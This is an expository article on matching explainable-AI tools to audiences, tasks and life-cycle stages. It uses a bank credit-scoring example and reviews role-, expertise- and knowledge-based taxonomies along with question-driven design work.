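# Matching Explanation Tools to Users and Tasks across the Machine-Learning Life Cycle

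## Background: explanation tools, their users and the stages of a model's life

A machine-learning model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from past data instead of from a programmer. Some models are small enough to read, but many others combine hundreds of small rules or millions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why they produced a particular output. Explanation tools are software that shows why a model gave an output, how it behaves in general, or how its developers built it. Their research field is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

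Financial firms already use such tools widely. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Three quarters of the firms used AI, and 81% of those used some explanation method. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of all uses. It adds up a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

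A bank might train a gradient-boosting model on its past loans to predict how likely an applicant is to repay. The model uses the applicant's income, debts, missed payments and length of credit history to produce a score from 0 to 100, and the bank normally refuses anyone below 60. The developer, who builds, tests and maintains the model, wants to know where the scores go wrong. The loan officer is a domain expert, trained in lending but not necessarily in machine learning, who must decide whether to follow the score on a particular application. The applicant is an end-user, with no training in either, who wants to know why the bank refused him and what he could change. An auditor, working for the bank or a regulator, cares mainly about whether the model as a whole obeys the law. All four are possible audiences for an explanation, and the specific thing each tries to do with it is an explanation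 task.

Lending is a common example in the literature, usually with much the same users. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM Research, uses a loan officer, a rejected applicant and a bank executive. Lo, Mishra and colleagues (2023) work through models of home-equity credit risk for loan companies, regulators, applicants and data scientists. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) notes that the EU's Consumer Credit Directive entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. Górski argues that a technical account of the model often gives applicants nothing they can use, and that the bank also owes them a legal justification.

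### What goes into an explanation tool and what comes out

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all applicants. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, links global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers.

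Tools also differ in whether the model needs a separate explanation. Anyone with the right background can follow a directly readable model from input to output. The usual readable models are logistic regression (which gives each input a fixed weight), small decision trees, and generalised additive models. Generalised additive models have the form f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), so each input contributes through its own function, and the developer can plot the whole contribution of an input such as income as one curve. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from running a second method on a finished model.

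Arya and colleagues define a readable model as one that most of its audience can understand, whereas Górski asks only that a person well versed in machine learning could in principle understand it. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add that a model is no longer readable once its structure is too complex for the person trying to understand it. On that view, the same logistic regression is readable to the developer but not to the applicant. Arya and colleagues also question how readable a model with tens of rules is, even when each rule is easy to understand.

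Post-hoc explanations may misstate what the model computed, a risk that readable models avoid. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that a small change to the input can produce a drastically different explanation.

Feature attribution is the most common kind of post-hoc tool. The user supplies the trained model and one applicant's record, usually with a sample of other records for comparison, and gets back one signed number for each input. If the average score is 70 and this applicant scores 48, an attribution might assign −15 points to his debts, −10 to missed payments and +3 to his income. SHAP, the best-known method, calculates these numbers with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple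 model's coefficients are the explanation. Both methods are local, but a developer can average the size of SHAP values over many applicants to rank the inputs globally. The procedure in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) starts with such a ranking and then trains a new, readable model on the top inputs alone.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), is a lender that rejects an applicant earning £30,000 but would have offered the loan at an income of £45,000. Given the model, the record and the desired output, a search program alters the record and reruns the model until it produces that output. The program doesn't need access to the model's internals. The change may involve several inputs at once. In *Interpretable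 Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), an applicant needs $5,000 more income and a balance $200 higher.

Many changes would reverse the same refusal, and someone has to choose among them. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists what researchers look for: the change should be small, involve few inputs, avoid anything the applicant cannot alter, and describe a person who could plausibly exist. Some of these aims conflict, and very similar methods can return different advice. Górski gives the example of a 55-year-old who learns that the bank would have approved him at 50. He cannot act on this, but his lawyer might be able to use it as evidence of age discrimination. Tools for "actionable recourse" narrow the search to steps the applicant can take, such as cancelling credit cards.

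Some tools explain a prediction by returning past cases. ProtoDash, part of the IBM toolkit that Arya and colleagues describe, searches the bank's files for a few applicants similar to the current one and gives each a weight. Influence methods instead find the training records that most affected a prediction or the finished model, which helps a developer find wrong labels. A record can be similar to the applicant's without having had much influence on the model. According to *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), the explanation "the bank also refused somebody like you" may help a developer validate the model but does little for the applicant.

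The simplest tool for viewing the whole model is a plot. To draw a partial dependence plot, a program sets every applicant's income to the same figure, averages the resulting scores, and repeats this for other figures. The resulting curve shows the average score at each income, but the average can hide differences between applicants. If a higher income raised the scores of salaried applicants and lowered those of the self-employed, the curve might be flat. Some tools therefore draw a separate curve for each applicant.

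A surrogate is a second, readable model that developers train on the first model's outputs instead of on actual repayments. An executive can read the surrogate, which might be a tree with five questions, but it informs her about the original only as far as the two agree, which researchers call fidelity. High average fidelity may still be the wrong target. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) analyses a regulator who audits a lender's credit score but can see only a limited amount of it. Both parties do best with an explanation that focuses on the aspects of the score that matter for aligning their preferences, and worse with one built from the inputs that best summarise the score on average.

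Error and data-slice analysis measures how often a model is wrong for different groups of records, without examining its inner workings. The developer supplies the predictions, the true outcomes and a way of grouping the records, and gets an error rate for each group. Suppose the model is correct for 90% of past loans overall but 70% of loans to the self-employed. The developer then knows which group to investigate, but not yet why the errors occur.

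The newest sort of explanation is text from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The prompt might contain the applicant's record, his score and the output of another tool, such as SHAP values, and the language model responds with a paragraph in ordinary words. If the prompt contains only the record and the score, the language model has no access to the loan model's arithmetic, so the paragraph is a guess at a plausible reason. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that a language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different text. TED, which is also in the IBM toolkit, is an older way to produce explanations in plain language. It trains on past decisions and the reasons loan officers gave for them, and returns both a decision and a reason in the officers' terms.

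### Six stages, from the first plan to maintenance

The life cycle of a model runs from defining the problem to monitoring the system in use. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui et al., 2020) divides it into six stages, extending CRISP-DM, an older industry standard for data mining that ended at deployment. *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross et al., 2023) uses the same six stages to organize its interviews with practitioners.

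| Stage | What happens to the loan model |
|---|---|
| Business and data understanding | The bank sets a goal, such as fewer defaults, checks whether its loan records can support it, and decides how explainable the model must be. |
| Data preparation | Developers choose the inputs, fill in missing incomes and remove faulty records. |
| Modelling | Developers train several candidates, beginning with simple ones, and compare them. |
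| Evaluation | Developers test the model on loans they held back from training and break the errors down by group. |
| Deployment | Loan officers try the model on live applications, with the old scoring rule as a fallback. |
| Monitoring and maintenance | The bank compares new applications with the training data and retrains the model when they drift apart. |

Developers also often return to earlier stages, for example going back to the data after a poor evaluation result. Studer and colleagues list explanation among the requirements in the first stage and among the qualities to weigh during modelling. In evaluation, they recommend that developers check with domain experts whether the inputs with the most effect are plausible. They cite an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs, which accuracy figures alone would not have exposed because the classifier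 did very well on its tests.

The users of explanations change over a model's life. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), developers are active at the beginning, and the auditor's role starts once a model exists and may recur at intervals. The applicant becomes involved only after deployment. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) makes explicit that counterfactual advice assumes the model will be the same when he applies again. He may spend a year raising his income by the advised amount, then find that the model has been retrained and requires a higher income.

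### How researchers test whether an explanation helps

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three levels of evaluation that later work still uses. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do a real task. For example, loan officers decide applications with and without the tool, and the experimenter counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the tool's explanations compared with ones written by a human colleague. Human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task, often with lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit than loan officers. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure as a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a model.

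The IBM toolkit includes faithfulness, an automatic measure of feature attributions that stands in for testing them with people. A program takes the input with the largest attribution, replaces it with a neutral value, records the probability the model now assigns to its original answer, restores the input and repeats this for the next one. If θ is the list of attributions, p the list of probabilities and ρ the correlation between them, the measure is φ = −ρ(θ, p). A high φ means that the probability tends to be lowest when the inputs with the largest attributions are replaced. The measure does not test whether a loan officer can use the attributions. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore reserve evaluation without people mainly for kinds of model that people have already tested, for immature methods, and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. But automatic measures dominate in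 practice, according to Stefanowski, who cites a review in which 97% of the papers said that explanations serve users while most included no user study.

Studies with people can measure different things. Perceived understanding is what participants report, such as how clear an explanation seemed or which of two they prefer. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people picked the best explanations of how an image classifier had recognised animals. A method called ProtoPNet won with 1,045 points, and ACE came second with 763. Respondents with no experience of explanation tools, however, preferred ACE. These scores don't show whether anyone could have predicted the classifier's next answer. Measured understanding is tested by asking participants for such predictions. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and must state what the model will output, whether or not that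 output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they must say what change to the input would produce a different output.

Trust is the confidence people place in the model, and task accuracy is how often their final decisions are right. Appropriate reliance is stricter than either because it requires people to follow the model's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Suppose the loan model is right on 80 of 100 applications. An officer who always follows it scores 80% and never catches an error. A second officer, who follows 76 of the 80 good recommendations and overrides 4 of the 20 bad ones, also scores 80% but relies on the model differently. A third, who follows 72 of the good ones and overrides 12 of the bad, scores 84%. An explanation that only raised trust would push all three towards always following the model, which would make the third officer less accurate.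 These counts are hard to make in a working bank because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### What a matching scheme claims

Arya and colleagues assume that no single approach to explanation always works best, and they offer a small decision tree for choosing one. Its questions include whether to explain the data or the model, whether to explain one case or all of them, and whether to use a readable model or a post-hoc method. The loan officer gets similar past applicants, the rejected applicant gets a method that finds which changes would alter the outcome, and the executive gets a surrogate model. Arya and colleagues justify these assignments with a reasoned scenario in which each person's wish leads to a branch of the tree. They add that a data scientist would usually make the choice on the others' behalf.

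Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a matrix with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and in each cell a measure of how well people performed the task with that method. One cell might record how much a decision tree fewer than four levels deep helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. They expected tasks to resemble each other in the user's expertise, the time available and the need for local or global explanation, but offered these as hypotheses to test and warned that filling each cell would be expensive. A matching scheme fills in the matrix before these measurements are made and adds the life cycle to it. It rests on the claim that audience, task and stage together determine which tool helps. This can be true only if the best tool changes when one of the three changes. If the same feature attribution served the officer, the applicant and the auditor equally well,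 the bank would not need a scheme.

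## How taxonomies classify audiences: by role, by expertise and by kind of knowledge

A designer who wants to give the officer, the applicant and the auditor different tools must first decide which people to group together. Most schemes group people by role, meaning what they do with the model, or by expertise, usually in machine learning. The designer then infers each group's needs from its label, so a poor grouping leads to poor choices of tool.

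### Roles around the model

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018) defines six roles. Creators own or build the system. Operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors use those outputs to make decisions. Decision subjects are the people those decisions affect, while data subjects are the people whose personal data was used in training. Examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can hold several roles. Tomsett and colleagues based the list on earlier papers and their discussions of many scenarios, and they call it a first draft.

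They derive each role's needs from its goals, then judge whether these call for explanations of particular outputs, transparency (meaning information about the system's inner workings and training data), or both. Creators want to improve the system and need both. Executors want to make good decisions, for which explanations are usually enough. Operators need explanations they can pass on to the executor, and need transparency only if they must understand the internals to ask the system good questions. Decision subjects want to know the reason for a decision so that they can challenge or change it. Data subjects never see an output, so only transparency helps them. Examiners need both, and the explanation they get for a past decision, such as an old refusal, should be identical to the one from the day of the decision.

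One of Tomsett and colleagues' scenarios is lending, where the developer is a creator, the applicant a decision subject and the auditor an examiner. Earlier applicants, whom the four-person example leaves out, are data subjects. The loan officer is harder to place. Tomsett and colleagues treat customer-facing staff as operators, and the senior employees who set the rule for acting on the score as executors. An officer who may overrule the score is both, so officers with the same job title could have different roles at two banks, depending on how much discretion each bank allows. Tomsett and colleagues also describe conflicts between roles, such as when the applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score but the lender worries that he will game the system if he understands it too well.

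Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) identify three roles in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, based on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies. Builders design, develop and test models. Breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, know enough about the field, the product or the law to find faults in a model, but don't necessarily know much machine learning. Consumers, such as doctors and bank representatives, use the outputs in their work. The loan developer is a builder, and the auditor is a breaker. The loan officer is a consumer when she handles applications and a breaker when developers ask her whether the model's inputs make sense. Several interviewees in finance consulted business analysts in this way before building a credit model.

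The needs in this scheme come from interviews. Builders want to examine single cases, rank the inputs and compare candidate models, and they struggle to present the results in terms that breakers understand. Bank representatives want a justification they can give a refused customer. They also want to know how to turn a refusal into an approval, because they have a strong interest in granting more loans. The definition of an executor doesn't imply that commercial motive, so the interviews add to Tomsett and colleagues' reasoning. Still, 17 of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and the account of what representatives want came from a bank's head of AI and a principal data scientist, so builders were describing the needs of consumers. The applicant appears only as the person to whom the representative must justify the refusal.

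### Rankings by expertise

*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of tools for visualising neural networks, groups people by how much they know about these networks. Model developers know the most, and their tools offer detailed diagnostics and control over many settings. Model users have some technical background but are new to neural networks, and may download a trained network to adapt to their own field. Non-experts usually have no prior knowledge, and most of the tools for them teach what a neural network is. Under this grouping, the bank's officer and the applicant would both be non-experts, but an introductory lesson on machine learning would not help the officer decide about an application or help the applicant understand his refusal.

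*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) reviews 226 papers and assigns eight design goals to three groups of users. AI novices are assumed to want to understand how the algorithm works, rely on it to the right degree, notice bias and see how it uses their data. Data experts, who include data scientists and domain experts, want to inspect, tune and select models. AI experts, who design the algorithms, want to interpret and debug them.

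The applicant is a novice, and the novices' goals suit him fairly well, although none of them is getting a different outcome. The officer fits the classification badly. As a domain expert, she belongs with the data experts, but she will never tune the model. She needs to know when to rely on it, which Mohseni et al. list as a goal for novices. Their examples of that goal include systems for critical decisions, for which they cite a study by Bussone and colleagues that tested healthcare professionals. The bank's developer might also be a data expert if her work consists of fitting standard models with standard software. Mohseni et al. warn that they separate the groups mainly "for organizational convenience" and that goals overlap. That is reasonable in a literature survey, but a designer who used the groups to decide what people need would give the officer the wrong tool.

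| Person | Tomsett and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* | Mohseni et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Creator | Builder | Model developer | AI expert or data expert |
| Loan officer | Operator, and executor if she can overrule the score | Consumer, sometimes breaker | Non-expert | Data expert |
| Applicant | Decision subject | No clear place | Non-expert | AI novice |
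| Auditor | Examiner | Breaker | Model user or non-expert, depending on training | Data expert or AI novice, depending on training |

### Three kinds of knowledge in three contexts

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) describe people by what they know instead of giving each a single label. They adapt three kinds of knowledge from research on professional expertise. Formal knowledge is textbook theory, acquired through long education. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory with tools, learned through demonstration and practice. Personal knowledge comes from taking part in something. It includes memories, tricks of the trade and the values of one's community, and is difficult to write down.

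Each kind can occur in three contexts, which are machine learning, the data domain and the milieu. The data domain is the field that the data describe, here lending. The milieu is the surroundings in which people encounter the system, including the physical setting, such as a bank branch, and the wider society and its history. The table below combines kinds and contexts into nine cells and fills them for the loan example. Each cell also gives the number of papers, out of 58 on explanation, in which Suresh and colleagues found people with that sort of knowledge.

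| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The developer knows the mathematics of gradient boosting. (15) | The developer can run the software that trains the model and computes SHAP values. (23) | The developer has a feel for which settings usually work. (2) |
| Data domain | The officer has studied credit risk. (19) | The officer can read a credit report and check an applicant's accounts. (17) | The officer remembers borrowers who recovered from a bad year, and the applicant knows why he missed his payments. (12) |
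| Milieu | The auditor has studied how past discrimination shaped lending. (4) | The applicant has used credit-score apps and automated loan sites. (10) | The applicant knows from experience how banks treat people in his neighbourhood. (13) |

The applicant would rank lowest on a scale from novice to expert, but in the grid he has knowledge that nobody at the bank has. For example, he may know that one of his missed payments was a clerical error, which would let him find a fault in the data that the developer cannot see. Suresh and colleagues therefore object to treating debugging as something only developers need.

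Suresh and colleagues also use lending to show why they included the milieu. An explanation in machine-learning terms would refer to the parts of the model, and one in terms of the data might describe skew in the training records. They consider both incomplete unless they also cover how the skew arose, for instance through redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, often because of the residents' race. They criticise counterfactual explanations for an applicant from such a neighbourhood who wants to contest a refusal, because telling him that he would have got the loan with $3,000 more income leaves it to him to change. They argue that evidence that the model treats people arbitrarily or unfairly would serve him better. Their argument is about power, and they did not test either explanation on applicants.

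Suresh and colleagues did test whether the grid can describe the existing literature. At least two of them coded each of the 58 papers, and they settled disagreements by discussion. A paper could count in several cells. All nine cells appeared in more than one paper, but some were far more common than others. Technical and professional knowledge dominated, with instrumental knowledge of machine learning in 23 papers and formal knowledge of the domain in 19. Personal knowledge of machine learning appeared in only two, both of which mentioned intuition, such as a researcher's sense of what makes a good explanation. Formal knowledge of the milieu appeared in four, whose examples included ethicists, ethics committees and students of information policy. Suresh and colleagues think researchers should fill this last gap, because such people understand the society in which a bank or a court uses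 its model.

Suresh and colleagues included only papers that discuss users, including those with the role and expertise schemes above, so their counts reflect how researchers write about audiences. A low count might mean that researchers neglect a group, or only that few people in that group use explanations. Suresh and colleagues also acknowledge that personal knowledge was the hardest kind to define, which alone could keep its counts down.

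Sorting people into cells also takes judgement. Suresh and colleagues describe the product managers from Hong and colleagues' interviews as having instrumental knowledge of the data domain in their text, but list these managers under the milieu in their table of results. They also place internal financial auditors in the table's domain row and Tomsett and colleagues' examiners in its milieu row, although both groups audit.

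### The doctor and the patient

Suresh and colleagues object to classifying people by role mainly because it conflates what a person knows with what a person needs. Their example is a model that helps with medical diagnosis. The doctor and the patient could both be consumers under Hong and colleagues' definition, and both are executors under Tomsett and colleagues', since the doctor decides which treatment to prescribe and the patient decides whether to go ahead with it. A designer who builds one explanation for "the executor" therefore has to serve both someone who can interpret laboratory values and someone who may not be able to.

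People who know different things can also need the same thing. An auditor may want to go through individual cases as a developer does, despite knowing much less about machine learning. Almost everyone wants to know whether the model deserves trust. People also learn while staying in the same role, so an officer may need a different explanation in her first week with the score than she does two years later. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe needs separately from knowledge, as a hierarchy of goals, objectives and tasks.

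Tomsett and colleagues had already run into the same difficulty when they debated who the executor was in their medical scenario. The doctor decides based on the model's advice and is accountable for the treatment, but the patient, or a parent if the patient is a child, has the final say. They listed both doctor and patient as executors.

Defenders of roles can partly answer this objection by pointing out that one person can hold several. In the same scenario, the doctor is an operator and an executor, while the patient is an executor and a decision subject, so their combinations of roles differ. Hong and colleagues give only professionals as examples of consumers, so the patient may not belong in that group. But neither combination accounts for medical knowledge. A cardiologist who falls ill has the same roles as any other patient but could follow a far more technical explanation. The objection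 is therefore right that a role does not determine what someone knows. Only experiments can establish whether this difference in knowledge matters for choosing a tool.

Expertise rankings avoid the mix-up over the cardiologist, but a single scale can't represent what a patient knows about living with an illness, or knowledge that carries over from one field to another. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews by Cai and colleagues in which medical practitioners wanted an introduction to AI but already expected its output to be imperfect because of their experience with other clinical technology.

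### The cost of finding out what people know

Classifying audiences by role is faster in practice than classifying them by knowledge, because a project team can tell from an organisation chart who builds, uses and audits the model, but not which of nine kinds of knowledge each person has.

Measuring even a small part of one person's knowledge is laborious. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire on how well people understand a model's inputs. An applicant who is told that his "income" was too low knows what this means, but he may not if the reason given is his "character". The team interviewed experts, held two focus groups, ran a pilot with 89 people and validated the result on a sample of 1,440. The questionnaire has 8 questions for each numerical input and 9 for each categorical one.

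The loan model's four inputs, all numerical, would therefore take 32 questions. The bank fraud model in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) has 87 inputs and would take at least 696. The answers are also self-reports, and users can feel sure of what an input means and be wrong. Rossberg and colleagues recommend that a bank survey a representative sample of a user group, rather than every user, and work with the average. A team that wants to measure knowledge must therefore define the groups first, and in practice it is likely to start with roles.

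However, Suresh and colleagues don't insist on a measurement for every cell. They suggest, for example, using the grid to recruit participants for experiments. If doctors are too hard to find, medical students might stand in for them because they share formal knowledge of medicine, but people without a loan applicant's personal experience may be poor substitutes in a study of loan explanations. Using the grid as a checklist in this way takes little more effort than using a list of roles. Suresh and colleagues also concede that "personal" and "milieu" are broad categories, which may eventually conflate separate things, as roles do. A finer grid would reduce that problem but be even harder to fill in.

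### Roles in the schemes of 2024 to 2026

Most designers of newer schemes still classify audiences by role, some more cautiously than others. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) begin with four reasons for explaining models that process language. The algorithmic reason, which applies to developers, is to build better models. The business reason covers decisions, legal compliance and customers' trust. The scientific reason concerns discovery, and the social reason concerns effects on society. Three of the four people in the loan example, the officer, the applicant and the auditor, would come under business. Calderon and Reichart then use the type of person to derive which explanations that person prefers. End-users and doctors need local explanations because they deal with single cases, while scientists and business decision-makers generally favour global ones.

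Calderon and Reichart support this with an analysis of 2,009 papers. A language model selected these from 14,676 retrieved papers and labeled the methods in them. Calderon and Reichart checked 100 papers by hand and found over 90% of the labels correct. Local explanations made up 66.5% of the explanations in healthcare papers but 25% in neuroscience papers. Explanations of a model's internal components were five times as common in language-processing research as outside it, and Calderon and Reichart conclude from this that non-developers care less about internals.

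Calderon and Reichart's comparison between developers and non-developers relies on a simplifying assumption, which they defend in a footnote, that most people with a stake in language-processing research are developers and most in other fields are not. A more serious problem is that the papers record which methods researchers chose, and a medical researcher's needs may differ from a patient's. Calderon and Reichart think many people outside language processing use SHAP and LIME "for the wrong reason", because the methods are familiar and the software is well documented. If so, the differences between fields are weak evidence of different needs.

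Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, criticise Calderon and Reichart for putting enterprises and end-users together, and for a class called "society" that could include everyone. They also reject job titles, since people with different titles may have the same goal. Their own framework has a designer settle who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. The "who" consists of four roles, each with a goal and a rating for two sorts of knowledge:

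| Role in Dhar and colleagues | Loan example | Domain knowledge | Technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Developer | Low | High |
| Operators | Loan officer | High | Low |
| Validators | Auditor | Medium | Medium |
| Subjects | Applicant | Low | Low |

The four people in the loan example fit these rows, and knowledge has its own columns. But each role has fixed knowledge ratings, so an applicant who is an accountant still gets "low" twice. Four years earlier, Suresh and colleagues had criticized the assumption that knowledge follows from role. Dhar and colleagues defend it by saying that the roles are guidance rather than rigid categories, that one person can hold several, and that each reflects a distinct mindset with its own constraints and accountability. They acknowledge that people within a role differ, for example a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor.

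Dhar and colleagues' worked example suggests that the user's role may have little influence on the choice of method. A clinician needs to know why a model predicts that a heart patient will soon be back in hospital. They choose SHAP, shown as a ranked bar chart, because the explanation must cover one patient and take little computing. Yet their own table of methods, which they describe as a set of starting points, lists the category that includes SHAP as best for developers and validators, not for operators such as clinicians. In this case, they chose a method based on the details of the task, against the table's recommendation for the role.

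Fixed roles are also still common in built systems. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, use language models to turn the same SHAP values into three texts, for a clinician, a patient and a data scientist. Every patient gets the patient version, however much they know about their condition. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* divides a bank's audience into compliance, user and developer groups, and claims that these match the framework's three axes "directly and cleanly". The users are fraud analysts and customer service agents, and there is no separate axis for customers whose payments the model blocks.

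Other work from 2026 puts less weight on grouping audiences. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) accepts that engineers, end-users and lawyers often require different kinds of explanation, but it describes explanation needs as highly individual and concludes that developers must determine them carefully in each case. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a single shared record of a model's behaviour, from which developers can derive different explanations as people with different goals and backgrounds require them.

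*GFGE* (2026) proposes a common framework for explanation methods, in which the right method depends on the question, the available evidence and the consequences of a mistake. One of its examples is a person affected by a decision, who may ask why it was made or what could change it. A feature attribution might answer the first question and a counterfactual explanation the second, even though the person's role and knowledge are the same.

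## From needs to questions, tasks and tool types

A matching scheme has to describe what people need as well as who they are. Suresh and colleagues describe needs with their hierarchy of goals, objectives and tasks, while other researchers sort needs by the questions people ask or by the properties of the explanation.

### Goals, objectives and tasks

Suresh and colleagues put two goals at the top of their hierarchy, understanding the model and trusting it. Both develop slowly, and the team doesn't expect any tool to deliver either one directly. Seven objectives come below these goals. In the loan example, the developer wants to debug or improve the model, and the auditor wants to check that it complies with the law. The officer wants to decide how to act on a score and to justify her decision to the applicant. The applicant may want to know how the bank uses his data or to contest the refusal,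 and a lawyer or activist might contest it on his behalf. The seventh objective is to learn about the domain, as when an analyst studies the model to find out why borrowers default.

The lowest level consists of five tasks, which a person can carry out directly. One task can serve several objectives, and one objective can require several tasks. The table shows the links that Suresh and colleagues illustrate and how many of their 58 papers mention each task.

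| Task | Objectives it serves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Assess whether one prediction is reliable | Deciding how to act, contesting | 5 |
| Detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | Contesting, compliance, improving the model, deciding how to act | 8 |
| Find out what information the model uses | Justifying a decision, understanding data use | 6 |
| Find out how different factors influence the output | Learning about the domain, compliance | 11 |
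| Learn the model's strengths and limitations | Deciding how to act, improving the model | 5 |

The literature covers the objectives unevenly. Improving the model and justifying a decision each appear in 21 papers, contesting a decision in 7 and understanding data use in 6. The papers on the last two mostly give legal arguments that people have these needs, and few develop tools. The applicant's objectives are therefore among those with the fewest tools.

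Checking for discrimination is a task that changes with the objective. Suppose the loan model marks applicants down for a short credit history. Recent immigrants usually have short histories, but those who get loans repay as reliably as anyone else. An immigrant who wants to contest a refusal needs evidence about his own case that he and a complaints body can understand. A counterfactual explanation could show that he would have got the loan with a six-year history instead of a one-year history, but he would need repayment figures for immigrants as a group to show that the rule is unfair to them.

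The developer looks for the same discrimination to improve the model, so she treats one refusal only as a sign of a wider problem. She would compare error rates across groups, check how many immigrants are in the training data, and perhaps add an input such as rent payments. Error and data-slice analysis would help her more than a counterfactual explanation of one case.

So the task alone does not determine the tool, as Suresh and colleagues accept. They describe counterfactual explanations as one way to carry out this task, which may be more or less appropriate depending on the person's knowledge, objective and surroundings. They do not specify when to use each tool, so a designer who follows them gets a precise description of the need but still has to find the tool.

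### A bank of questions

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, represent each need as a question about the model and link that question to methods that can answer it. To build their question bank, they condensed published taxonomies into nine kinds of explanation method, such as local feature importance and counterfactual examples, and then looked for questions that each could answer. Four question types (how, why, why not and what if) came from Lim and Dey, who had collected users' questions about software that responds to its surroundings. Liao and colleagues added two more because existing methods could answer them, and three for facts about the data, output and performance.

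A year later, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) gave a fuller guide that matches the nine categories to named tools, as part of a process for working with users. The table applies the guide to the loan model.

| Category | Example question | Kind of answer, with examples of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did this applicant score 48? | The most important inputs (LIME, SHAP), a rule that guarantees the result (Anchors), or similar applicants with the same result (ProtoDash) |
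| Why not | Why did he not reach 60? | The changes that approval would require (CEM), or typical approved applicants (ProtoDash) |
| How to be that | What could he change to reach 60? | Changes to the inputs (CEM, DiCE and other counterfactual methods) |
| How to still be this | How far could an approved applicant's income fall before the bank refused her? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the same result (CEM, Anchors) |
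| What if | What would he score if he paid off his credit card? | The output for the altered input (What-If Tool, partial dependence plots) |
| How | How does the model score applicants in general? | Ranked inputs, rules or a surrogate model |
| Data | Which past loans did the developer use for training? | Documentation of the data (datasheets) |
| Output | What does the score mean, and how should the officer use it? | Documentation of the model (model cards) |
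| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each prediction, model cards |

The Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) finds the least information that is enough to keep a result, and what must be absent for the result to hold. DiCE searches for a varied set of counterfactual explanations.

Most of the bank's questions have a tool beside them because the bank grew out of the methods. To find out whether users ask these questions, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 people who design AI products at IBM. Each listed the questions users asked about a product, then went through cards showing the bank's categories. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 (73%) fitted a category. Liao and colleagues dropped 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and drew five new forms of question from the remaining 24, covering matters such as how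 the system changes over time. The 73% may be somewhat high, since the count includes questions that came up in the rest of the interview, when the cards were on show. The figure also relies on designers' reports of what users want.

"Why" questions came up for every product, and the designers often ranked them first. They repeatedly ranked questions about performance last, because they thought lay users would struggle to interpret accuracy figures. "Why not" questions were also common, but available tools handled them badly. One designer of a sales-inventory tool complained that LIME would attribute a poor sales forecast to a garment's "boot cut" without showing whether a skinny cut would do better. Only three user questions concerned what-ifs or how to get a different output, although counterfactual explanations are usually recommended for applicants. But the products were mostly for professionals,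 such as doctors and business analysts, so the low number is weak evidence of what applicants want to know when a bank turns them down.

The designers said that needs vary with five factors, which are the motive for wanting an explanation, the stage of use, the type of algorithm or data, the decision at stake, and the type of user. Role and expertise fall under only the last of these. Liao and colleagues conclude that lists of needs by role may be too coarse for design work. Their evidence is the opinion of designers at one company, but it counts against schemes that match roles directly to tools.

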